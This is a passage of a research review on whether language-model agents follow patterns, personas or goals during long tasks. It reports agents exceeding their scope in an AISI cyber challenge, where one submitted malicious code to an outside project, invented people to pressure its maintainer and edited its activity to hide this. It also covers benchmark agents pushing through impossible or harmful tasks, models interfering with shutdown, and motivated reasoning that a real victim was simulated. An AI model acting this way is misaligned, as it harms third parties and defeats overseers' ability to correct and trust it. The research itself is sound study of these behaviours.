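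A persona also affects which tasks a model favours. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict the choices from the models' activations. They then showed Gemma harmful and harmless tasks that it had apparently just completed. With the default persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones, but with an evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate text-encoding model still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. Pushing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction could move its chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%.

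An agent's apparent attachment to its task could therefore depend on its persona. But Gilg and colleagues assigned the personas in the prompt and tested single choices, so they did not test whether a long run of work can create a persona that keeps the agent on task.

### Persona drift

If an agent stays on task because it stays in character, a change of character could make it stray from the task. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that such changes happen because developers never fully define the Assistant, so the model fills the gaps from other text.

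Lu and colleagues measured drift along their axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. Each model had 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the user wanted help with coding or writing, and moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This suggests that ordinary task work keeps models close to the Assistant persona, although the models tested either weren't trained to reason or had reasoning switched off.

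The drift persisted less than the view might suggest. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position, though the message itself reflects the earlier conversation. In one example, Qwen played a broker of illegal stock tips. After then answering a series of ordinary how-to questions, it moved back towards the Assistant and refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. A claims agent working through a queue gets few new messages from a user, so any such correction would have to come from what its tools return.

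*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison because it uses real coding sessions. The researchers collected 57 sessions and tested 23 models on one of 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points, they copied the session and asked the model unrelated questions in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, so that the questions couldn't affect the original. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. The researchers measured drift as the difference between the average rating after meaningless text of the same length and the average after the real session.

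In 17 of the 23 models, ratings fell by at least 0.30. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The size of the effect depends heavily on the rater, and across all sessions five raters disagreed even about whether ratings fell or rose on average. The timing is more informative, because the change was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction barely affected it. Sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so a model's own commitments in one project can't have caused it.

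Ding and colleagues also found that models still identified themselves as AI assistants after real sessions, but their tone and willingness to express preferences had changed. A claims agent that becomes chattier may still apply the policy as before. The researchers also pushed activations along one axis, the only one they tried, and this did not reproduce the drift scores. So a change in how a model talks about itself may not be the same as movement along an internal persona direction.

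A simpler explanation for some drift is that, as a conversation grows, the model may pay less attention to the instructions at the top, including any description of its role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models can depart from instructions within eight rounds. Fading attention would explain a slow loss of an assigned role better than it would explain the early and steady change in the coding sessions.

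### Which character is processing the claims?

The claims agent could be playing either of two respectable characters. A diligent claims processor would keep the queue moving and follow the office's established practice, so at step seven it would deny the claim for the slow leak. An honest assistant would accept the claim as on time and tell the company about the earlier denials. Either character could have written the first six steps, so we can't predict what the agent will do just from knowing that it stays in character.

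An invented example shows what else the view needs. Suppose training and the company's instructions make the odds 1 to 9 in favour of the processor. Both characters would have made the same honest mistake before they saw the clause, so the five denials leave these odds unchanged. Once the clause is in view, suppose the processor denies a valid late-looking claim 80% of the time and the honest assistant does so 5% of the time. The chance of a denial at step seven is then

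0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%.

If the agent denies the claim, the odds become 16 to 9 in the processor's favour, and the chance of a denial on the next similar claim rises to 53%. If it decides the claim correctly, the chance of a denial on the next one falls to about 7%. In the earlier example of careless steps, a sixth careless step after five would have raised the chance of another only from 49% to 50%. On the character view, an action matters as evidence about whoever took it, and a denial is much weaker evidence if the agent had not read the clause.

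An experimenter could test this by giving agents prefilled histories with the same six denials. The clause would appear after all six denials in one version and before the last two in the other. Both versions would repeat the clause at the end so that it is equally visible. If denials made with knowledge of the clause are evidence of a worse character, agents given the second version should deny more of the claims that follow.

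### Fitting a persona after the fact

A critic can object that almost any behaviour fits some character. The view can explain an agent that denies the seventh claim as playing a processor, and one that owns up as playing an honest assistant. Marks and colleagues can also attribute odd behaviour to a model's failure to portray the character properly. They suggest, for example, that Haiku contradicted itself about 3 + 5 because it was struggling to combine an Assistant who says no to simple arithmetic questions with one who knows the answer. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing Haiku's answer.

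Defenders of this view can answer the objection only if they can identify the character before the agent acts. Ding and colleagues' method could be adapted for this. A researcher would copy the run after step six and ask the copy whether it would report a mistake that nobody else had noticed. The answer would have to predict step seven better than the task and history alone do.

Lu and colleagues did something similar with chatbots. They measured Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis while it answered a harmless question in one of 275 roles, and then made a harmful request. Positions further from the Assistant were associated with more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across their models. Position therefore helps predict harmful replies, but leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that the axis measures distance from the Assistant, not which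 character has replaced it. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

If agents have learned to stay in character, those that have knowingly denied valid claims should also become less candid elsewhere, such as when summarizing the week's work for a supervisor. A broad version of the pattern view could explain further denials by supposing that a negligent process is writing the file. If the process is a character, changing the agent's persona but not the history should also change its decisions about claims along with its tone.

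Finally, the view needs a rule for what counts as a failed portrayal. A researcher could first check, in a new conversation, whether the model can work out the deadline from the clause. If it can, and the agent still denies the seventh claim after giving answers that indicated an honest assistant, the view's prediction was wrong, and the denial should not be excused as an arithmetic error.

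## The view that agents adopt the goal of the task

The goal-commitment view holds that the claims agent has adopted the company's goal of deciding claims under the policy. If so, the agent should change its behaviour as soon as it finds the clause at step six. It should accept the claim for the slow leak and reopen the earlier claims, because wrongly denying them didn't meet the company's goal. It should do both even though nothing in its history resembles either step.

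Claiming that a system has a goal is easier than saying what evidence would show that it doesn't. Philosophers of action, and the AI researchers who borrowed from them in the 1990s, defined commitment to a goal precisely enough to test for it.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

*A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso, 2024) notes that people use the word "commitment" for faithfulness to a promise, for a robust disposition to pursue a goal, and for determination to stick to it. Philosophers of action usually connect commitment with intention, and much of their work builds on Michael Bratman's. Rao and Georgeff explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) that most theories reduced intentions to beliefs and desires, while Bratman gave intentions a distinct role as partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out.

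Someone who intends to clear the claims queue today has already decided to do it. They don't reconsider each time an email arrives, although they would if the building caught fire. Bratman argued that people need such intentions because they have limited time to think and have to plan around their own future actions. The plan to clear the queue is partial because it leaves much of the detail for later, such as which claim to open first.

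Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned this idea into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Let p be the state the agent wants to bring about and q its reason for wanting it, and let B mean "the agent believes that". The agent keeps p as a goal at least until

B(p) or B(p will never be true) or B(not q).

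Before dropping a goal, the agent must believe that it has reached the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer applies. Cohen and Levesque used this to account for three things that Bratman thought intentions do. An intention gives the agent problems to solve, such as how to get a missing surveyor's report, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to check whether an action worked and, if not, to try again.

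Every condition in the rule concerns what the agent believes, so a committed agent with false beliefs can abandon a goal it could have reached or keep pursuing one that is already complete. The rule does not mention harm. An agent may foresee that its work will hurt someone without intending to hurt them, and it has grounds to stop only if avoiding harm is one of its other goals or part of its reason for having this one.

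### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff distinguished three commitment strategies. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent drops it in either case, and also when it no longer wants the result.

If the claims database went offline for good, a blind agent would keep sending queries, while single-minded and open-minded agents would stop. If the company cancelled the job while the database was still working, blind and single-minded agents would both carry on, because the claims would be unfinished and the agents could still decide them. An open-minded agent would stop only if the cancellation changed its goals. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, that depends on whether q, the condition for keeping the goal, is "the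 company wants these claims decided" or something that remains true after the cancellation.

So an agent that stops when the user withdraws a task must be committed to it as something worth doing only while the user wants it done. An agent without this condition could work through the queue in exactly the same way, and nobody would notice the difference until someone tried to cancel the task.

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff set out to connect this theory with working software, in which beliefs, desires and intentions are explicit parts of the design. A programmer can choose the agent's commitment strategy. Nobody chooses a language model's strategy in this way, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

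The definitions suggest that when an obstacle blocks one method, a committed agent should look for another that serves the same end, including methods absent from its history. It should ignore things that merely look like progress, and it should stop when it learns that the end is achieved, impossible or withdrawn. An experimenter could tell the claims agent at step seven that another office has already settled the leak claim. If the agent issues a decision anyway, it is probably continuing an activity rather than pursuing a goal, or it doesn't believe the message.

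### What training on outcomes rewards

Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks gives a reason to expect the first of these behaviours. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a training task allows four attempts and that there are four methods, each with an independent 50% chance of working. An agent that repeats one method succeeds half the time, since a method that fails once will fail again. An agent that switches after each failure succeeds with probability

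1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

Training on outcomes would therefore strengthen switching. The obstacles and useful methods vary across thousands of tasks, so no fixed routine works on all of them. Working out what the user wants and searching for something that achieves it would work on many more.

The same reward does little to teach an agent when to stop. If the score depends only on completing the task, an agent gets nothing on an impossible task, whether it correctly reports the problem or keeps trying. If it also sometimes mistakes hard tasks for impossible ones, stopping will lower its average score. Developers can change this by including impossible and cancelled tasks in training and rewarding the agent for recognising them. Without such tasks, training on outcomes may produce something closer to blind commitment than to open-minded commitment.

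However, a model could earn the same rewards with a large collection of habits, each suited to certain obstacles.

### Goals that hold in some contexts only

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue between two writers on AI risk, is about how far such habits would extend. One of them, Matt, distinguishes two kinds of system. The first works towards one fixed goal in every context. The second can work towards goals capably, but its goals, if it has any, depend on the context. Matt thinks high capability requires only the second kind, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous.

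Their test case is an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning, which requires it to set objectives, break them into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. Matt thinks that if it ran short of computing power, it might not break into a server to get more, even if it knew how. It wouldn't need a rule against hacking, because it might have learned to combine the kinds of tactic that researchers use, so that hacking never came up as an option. Matt also thinks that a system can know things it doesn't use in planning, and that the same model might search ahead to plan chess moves but choose jokes by repeating ones it has seen.

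The other writer replies that research constantly requires people to notice what they don't know, find it out and use it. A system that had learned to do this in thousands of situations would have learned to widen the range of things it plans with, and it would be odd if that ability failed only for knowledge about servers. The writer also claims that any truly new project would include more than ten steps that are further from the training data than stealing computing power is. Matt can't refute this, but both agree that "further" needs a better definition, since what matters is which situations the training process treats as similar.

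The claims agent could have a goal of Matt's limited kind. It might search the policy, the customer's file and the repair invoices with ingenuity to decide the current claim, yet never reopen a closed one, because it plans only for the current claim. An observer who saw only the closed files might conclude that it had no goal.

### Keys and doors in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the Project Telos study *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a simple agent that had to reach a goal square in a two-dimensional grid, one move at a time. The model was given the whole grid as text, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best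 available one.

The agent's accuracy fell as the grids got harder, from 97.3% of moves on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in mazes. We would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach the goal square but has limited ability. Rotating or reflecting a grid, swapping its rows with its columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

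In another version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, although fetching the key could mean moving away from the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Some of those moves would have been toward the key by chance, and only about 3% of all moves were mistakes.

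When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. It succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key, but with 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys often matter in games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association. If so, the agent was pursuing the goal with some interference from familiar patterns.

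The experiment tests only some of the marks of commitment. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the agent didn't have to discover a new method after an old one failed. The experimenters also didn't move the goal out of reach or cancel the task partway. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than a goal, so they examine the model's internals in the other half of their study.

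### Impossible and self-defeating tasks

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. It tests for "blind goal-directedness", the paper's term for a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The tasks fall into three groups of 30. In the first, a harmless-sounding request becomes harmful once the agent sees the files involved. The second leaves out details the agent needs, and the third contains contradictory or impossible requests.

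The researchers tested nine models from 2025 or earlier and allowed at most 15 steps per task. Another model judged whether each agent showed an intention to go ahead blindly and whether it carried that out.

| Kind of task | Agent intended to go ahead | Agent carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing details | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
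| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Completion was lowest in the third group partly because nearly half of those tasks were impossible. One request was for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that held 54 gigabytes. After failing through the graphical interface, some agents turned to powerful system commands, which in some runs left the virtual machine unable to start. These agents switched methods when the first one failed, as a committed agent would, but kept going when the goal was plainly impossible. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, this is blind commitment if the agents understood that they couldn't succeed. At least one did, since Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the request was unrealistic and then went ahead because the user had asked.

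Other tasks fit the benchmark's name less well. In one, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by making a change that would let anyone read them. An agent committed to protecting the files would refuse the change or choose a safer setting. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a safer setting existed and then applied the unsafe one. Shayegani and colleagues count this as blind goal-directedness too, but the agent followed the user's stated method at the expense of the user's goal, which is better evidence of obedience to the wording of an instruction than of commitment to a goal.

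The 80.8% figure also doesn't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably elicited the behaviour. In a check against human ratings of 48 runs, the judge flagged every case of blind intention, but about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm.

When the researchers asked agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, the rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. If these models had adopted the goal blindly, a request to reflect shouldn't have made so much difference. They may have been able to recognise the problem all along but not checked for it, since the transcripts contain a lot of reasoning about where to click and little about whether to click.

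### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a much more capable agent went considerably further during a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

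In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the challenge and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also tried to reach people directly. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

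Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to the agent persistently pursuing a hard task. The agent repeatedly changed its methods but kept looking for the same data. This is one of the clearest examples in this literature of an agent finding new ways to pursue the same goal, which copying earlier actions would not explain.

In some runs, however, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. AISI says this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately. No one had explicitly told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and it may have thought they were part of the exercise. In that case, it was pursuing the goal under a false belief.

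The incident also bears on the dispute about stolen computing power. An agent departed from the methods its operators intended and broke rules to get what it needed. But this challenge already involved breaking into systems, so breaking into outsiders' systems is a smaller step than it would be for an agent running machine-learning experiments.

### Replaying the incident

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the false-belief explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. They took the record of the worst run, condensed it at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and inserted up to 16 clarifications. These indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the challenge and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools,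 so it could do no harm.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications in place. In separate copies, the researchers asked it directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued under conditions where they gave this answer when asked. For three of them, though, the gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

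Adding an explicit section forbidding the attack had a much larger effect, with Mythos 5 continuing in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that it continued at all, but note that such an order would normally come from the user or the developer's instructions, not from a summary of past work. The order ruled out one way of completing the challenge but left the challenge itself in place. The comparison suggests that this model gave far more weight to a direct prohibition than to information that its method would hurt somebody.

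Goal commitment can explain that difference, since harm is not one of the conditions for dropping a goal. Matt's idea of context-dependent goals offers another explanation, which is that the model's concern for outsiders may govern its answers to questions but influence it much less during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to such tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training.

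The condensed history already showed an attack in preparation, so these replays can't separate the effect of the goal from that of earlier actions. A second experiment comes closer to doing so. The researchers built 100 simulated challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts to solve it by other means, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less.

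When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. Both models gave up a method, but Mythos 5 would presumably have used it if it could. The low rates for the newest Claude models are hard to interpret because those models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain because it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

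### Beliefs that suit the goal

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument for this claim that they judged clearly invalid. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer must be simulated because a responsible challenge would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes that the challenge required the attack. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence.

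The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. If so, this would undermine the safeguards in Cohen and Levesque's definition, under which an agent drops a goal when it believes certain things. If the goal influences those beliefs, an agent that seems open-minded may behave like a blind one.

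The invalid arguments all favoured simulation, which may have a less troubling explanation. A model that had spent much of its training in simulated environments might tend to conclude that any situation is simulated, whatever its goals. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a task that the model could finish only if the people involved were real. A model with this general tendency would still conclude that they were simulated, whereas one whose reasoning served the task would begin to conclude that they were real.

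### Shutdown instructions

In 2025, a dispute over shutdown raised the question of whether agents give up a goal when someone withdraws it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on, in some runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The models may only have been trying to finish the problems, though many readers took the interference as a sign of self-preservation.

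Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that the models' instructions were unclear. The models had been told to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but not which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade later tried clearer instructions on a wider set of models and reported that they reduced interference with the shutdown but did not eliminate it in every model.

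The compliance is strong evidence against self-preservation and blind commitment in the models concerned. It is weaker evidence against goal commitment in general, since an agent that wants the problems solved because the user does would also stop on learning that the user cares more about the shutdown. The remaining interference is harder to explain by unclear instructions, unless the clearer wording was still ambiguous. The three runs in which Mythos 5 attacked despite the prohibition may also reflect unclear instructions, because the rest of its summary still described the attack as the plan.

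An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the instructions equally unclear and changing what the shutdown would interrupt. In one version, the shutdown would cut off an unfinished set of problems. In the other, the problems would already be complete, and the shutdown would conflict only with a standing instruction to leave the computer running with its settings unchanged. If unclear priorities were the whole explanation, models should interfere with the shutdown about equally often in both versions. If they interfered mainly when problems remained unsolved, they were probably pursuing the task.

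## Whether the three views are rivals, and where their predictions part

If the claims agent accepts the claim for the slow leak and reopens the earlier ones, it may be pursuing the company's goal, playing an honest assistant or continuing the file as a careful handler would. Since all three views can explain the same run, they may be different descriptions of one process.

### Predicting an author who has a goal

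Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a reason to think so. People usually write for a purpose. In Andreas's account, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I on the basis of them, and produces the text U:

(B, D) → I → U.

A language model sees only text during training, but it can predict the rest of a document better if it can infer the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions from its opening. Andreas claims that models sometimes form rough, partial representations of these states, which then shape what the models write, much as a person's intentions shape what they say.

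If this is right, the claims agent could be continuing a pattern by pursuing a goal. It would infer from the file that the author wants claims decided under the policy, and produce the step such an author would take. The character view is also compatible with this account, since an author with settled beliefs and desires is more or less a character.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. Afterward, 31% of the articles it produced were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with the third kind. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's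 internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

Like the simulators described earlier, the network has no consistent opinions of its own. It takes on an author's beliefs only from the text so far, and an agent could acquire a goal in the same way.

Andreas also cites a test of language models on questions that people on the internet often get wrong. When the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model seems to have been predicting a different author each time. Andreas stresses that such results cover only narrow parts of what people believe and want. The models were also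 old, and no simulated author ran into an obstacle or had a task cancelled. The results show that a model can take on an author's aim, but not that it would keep or drop that aim when it should.

### Levels of explanation

Another argument for compatibility is that the views answer different questions. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr held that to understand a machine that processes information, we need to know what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. For example, a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect the order of their goods not to affect the bill, and expect returning an item to cancel its cost. The register may add digits from right to left and carry, using gears or transistors. Explaining what it does in terms of addition is compatible with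 explaining it in terms of gears.

Goal commitment could likewise explain what an agent is doing and why, while copying circuits explain how. But the pattern view also offers an explanation of what the agent is doing and why. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme, placing induction heads at the level of physical parts and next-token prediction at the top level, as the problem the model is trained to solve. The two views compete at that top level, because the pattern view holds that the agent is working out what text comes next, while the goal view holds that it is working out how to get the claims decided.

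The two answers lead us to expect different mistakes. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted letters with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is the more common number in text. A system that was simply counting should be about as accurate at 29 as at 30.

Marr also thought that behaviour could reveal which procedure a system uses. Different procedures for the same computation tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had to give up their first account of how the brain matches the two eyes' images because of evidence from human perception, but they kept their theory of what the brain was computing. So even explanations at different levels can make different predictions, which an experiment could test.

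### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or we can assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behavior we can predict well this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

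For Dennett, then, an agent has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour from that goal, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it gives us good predictions is a matter of fact. Dennett's own example of a lectern shows how goals could seem too easy to have. The lectern supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and invented the belief and desire to match. We make the same mistake if we read the claims agent's file and then choose a goal that fits it.

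MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Roughly, they compare how well a goal predicts a system's actions with how well random guessing does:

score = average of log P(action | goal) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions, and the prediction allows for a pursuer of the goal with any level of skill. A mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

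The score depends on which outcomes the goal concerns. Any system that acts predictably can get a perfect score for the "goal" of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. For the claims agent, we should ask whether its actions get money to people who are owed it, rather than whether its log reads like a claims handler's.

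There is some evidence that the intentional stance works for current models, at least for beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its degree of belief about each case, then used that number to predict its other answers. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. These were single decisions, so we can't tell from the results how well a goal would predict a model's behavior over a long run.

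### Changing one thing at a time

During ordinary work, an agent's goal, history and character all favour the same next step. For example, an agent whose job is to process claims has usually been processing them already, and acting like someone who does that for a living. We can't learn which of these matters by watching more such runs, so an experimenter has to change one and keep the others the same.

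*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This suggests testing an agent by blocking its usual method, or by telling it that nothing is left to achieve. The table gives each view's predictions for these two changes and three others. The pattern column assumes the literal version of the pattern-continuation view, and the self-consistency column assumes that the agent tries to act consistently with its past conduct.

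| Change | Pattern continuation | Learned self-consistency | Goal commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the history but keep its facts | Behaviour shifts towards whatever the new wording resembles | Little change, unless the wording suggests a different character | No change |
| Attribute the history to another author | No change if the actions look the same | The agent follows the earlier actions less, since they are no longer its own | No change, unless the record now seems less reliable |
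| Change the goal | The agent carries on as before | The agent resists the change, or makes it and explains why | The agent switches to actions that serve the new goal |
| Block the usual means | The agent repeats the blocked action or something close to it | The agent tries methods that fit its earlier conduct | The agent looks for any acceptable method that works |
| Announce that the goal is met | The agent goes on to the next similar action | The agent stops if stopping fits how it has presented itself | The agent stops, if it believes the announcement |

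A model like the one Andreas describes would fall between the pattern and goal columns. It would treat a new instruction as evidence about the author and weigh it against the history, as in the Bayesian sum. It should therefore be slower to switch after fifty steps towards the old goal than after five, whereas an agent committed to a goal only until the user withdraws it should switch immediately in both cases. The two could still behave identically if the model had learned that its author always obeys the latest instruction, because then no amount of history would outweigh a new instruction.

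As in the grid world, an agent may fail a test in the table because it lacks the ability to pass. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities, so a clumsy agent that does its best still counts as fully goal-directed. An experimenter who blocks the claims agent's usual method should first check that the agent can find the alternative when asked to. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behaviour could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, for example that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new settings. Language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

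### An invented example

Suppose the company tells its agent either to keep waiting times short or to keep mistaken payments low. The agent can pay a small claim immediately, which serves the first goal, or refer it to a human adjuster, which serves the second. In its history, it has either paid the last eight small claims immediately or referred all eight. The invented figures below give the share of runs in which it pays the ninth claim immediately.

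| | History A | History B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Goal B | 45% | 3% | 24% |
| Average | 71.5% | 31.5% | |

The average effects are

goal: 79 − 24 = 55 percentage points,
history: 71.5 − 31.5 = 40 percentage points.

Changing the history changes the figure in at least one row, and changing the goal changes it in at least one column, so neither the goal nor the history alone explains the figures.

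Ordinary use would mostly produce the 98% and 3% cases, in which the history agrees with the goal. Someone who had seen only those cases could attribute the whole 95-point difference to either the history or the goal.

The sizes of these effects may depend on the setup, so they don't show that the agent is somewhat more goal-driven than history-driven in general. The 40 points might become 70 with eighty earlier claims instead of eight, and a vaguer instruction might reduce the 55. The 60% average also doesn't show whether the agent is undecided about every claim or nearly always pays some immediately and nearly always refers the others. Repeating each claim many times would distinguish these two cases.

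The effect of the history need not come from pattern continuation, either, because an agent committed to the company's goals might take eight referrals as a sign that the company prefers referrals. An experimenter could test this by adding a note that the earlier decisions followed an instruction the company has since withdrawn. If the history still had a large effect, pattern continuation and self-consistency would be the better explanations. Attributing the eight decisions to another handler would help to distinguish between those two.

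The figures are also consistent with a model that treats the goal and the history as separate pieces of evidence. If each kind of author always behaved as its type would, changing the history would multiply such a model's odds of immediate payment by the same factor under either goal. Replacing history B with history A multiplies the odds by about 33 under goal A and 26 under goal B, which is as close as we could expect from rounded percentages.

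### Questions of fact and questions of words

In the related debate over whether language models contain models of the world, Andreas (2025), in *Language Models as World Models?*, says that some of the questions are about terminology but the most important are empirical. The same seems true here. The empirical questions include how strongly a long history holds an agent to an old goal, whether the agent finds new methods, and whether it stops when there is nothing left to do. But if an agent did everything in the goal column, whether to call it a committed claims handler or a very good prediction of one would be largely a question of terminology. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one.

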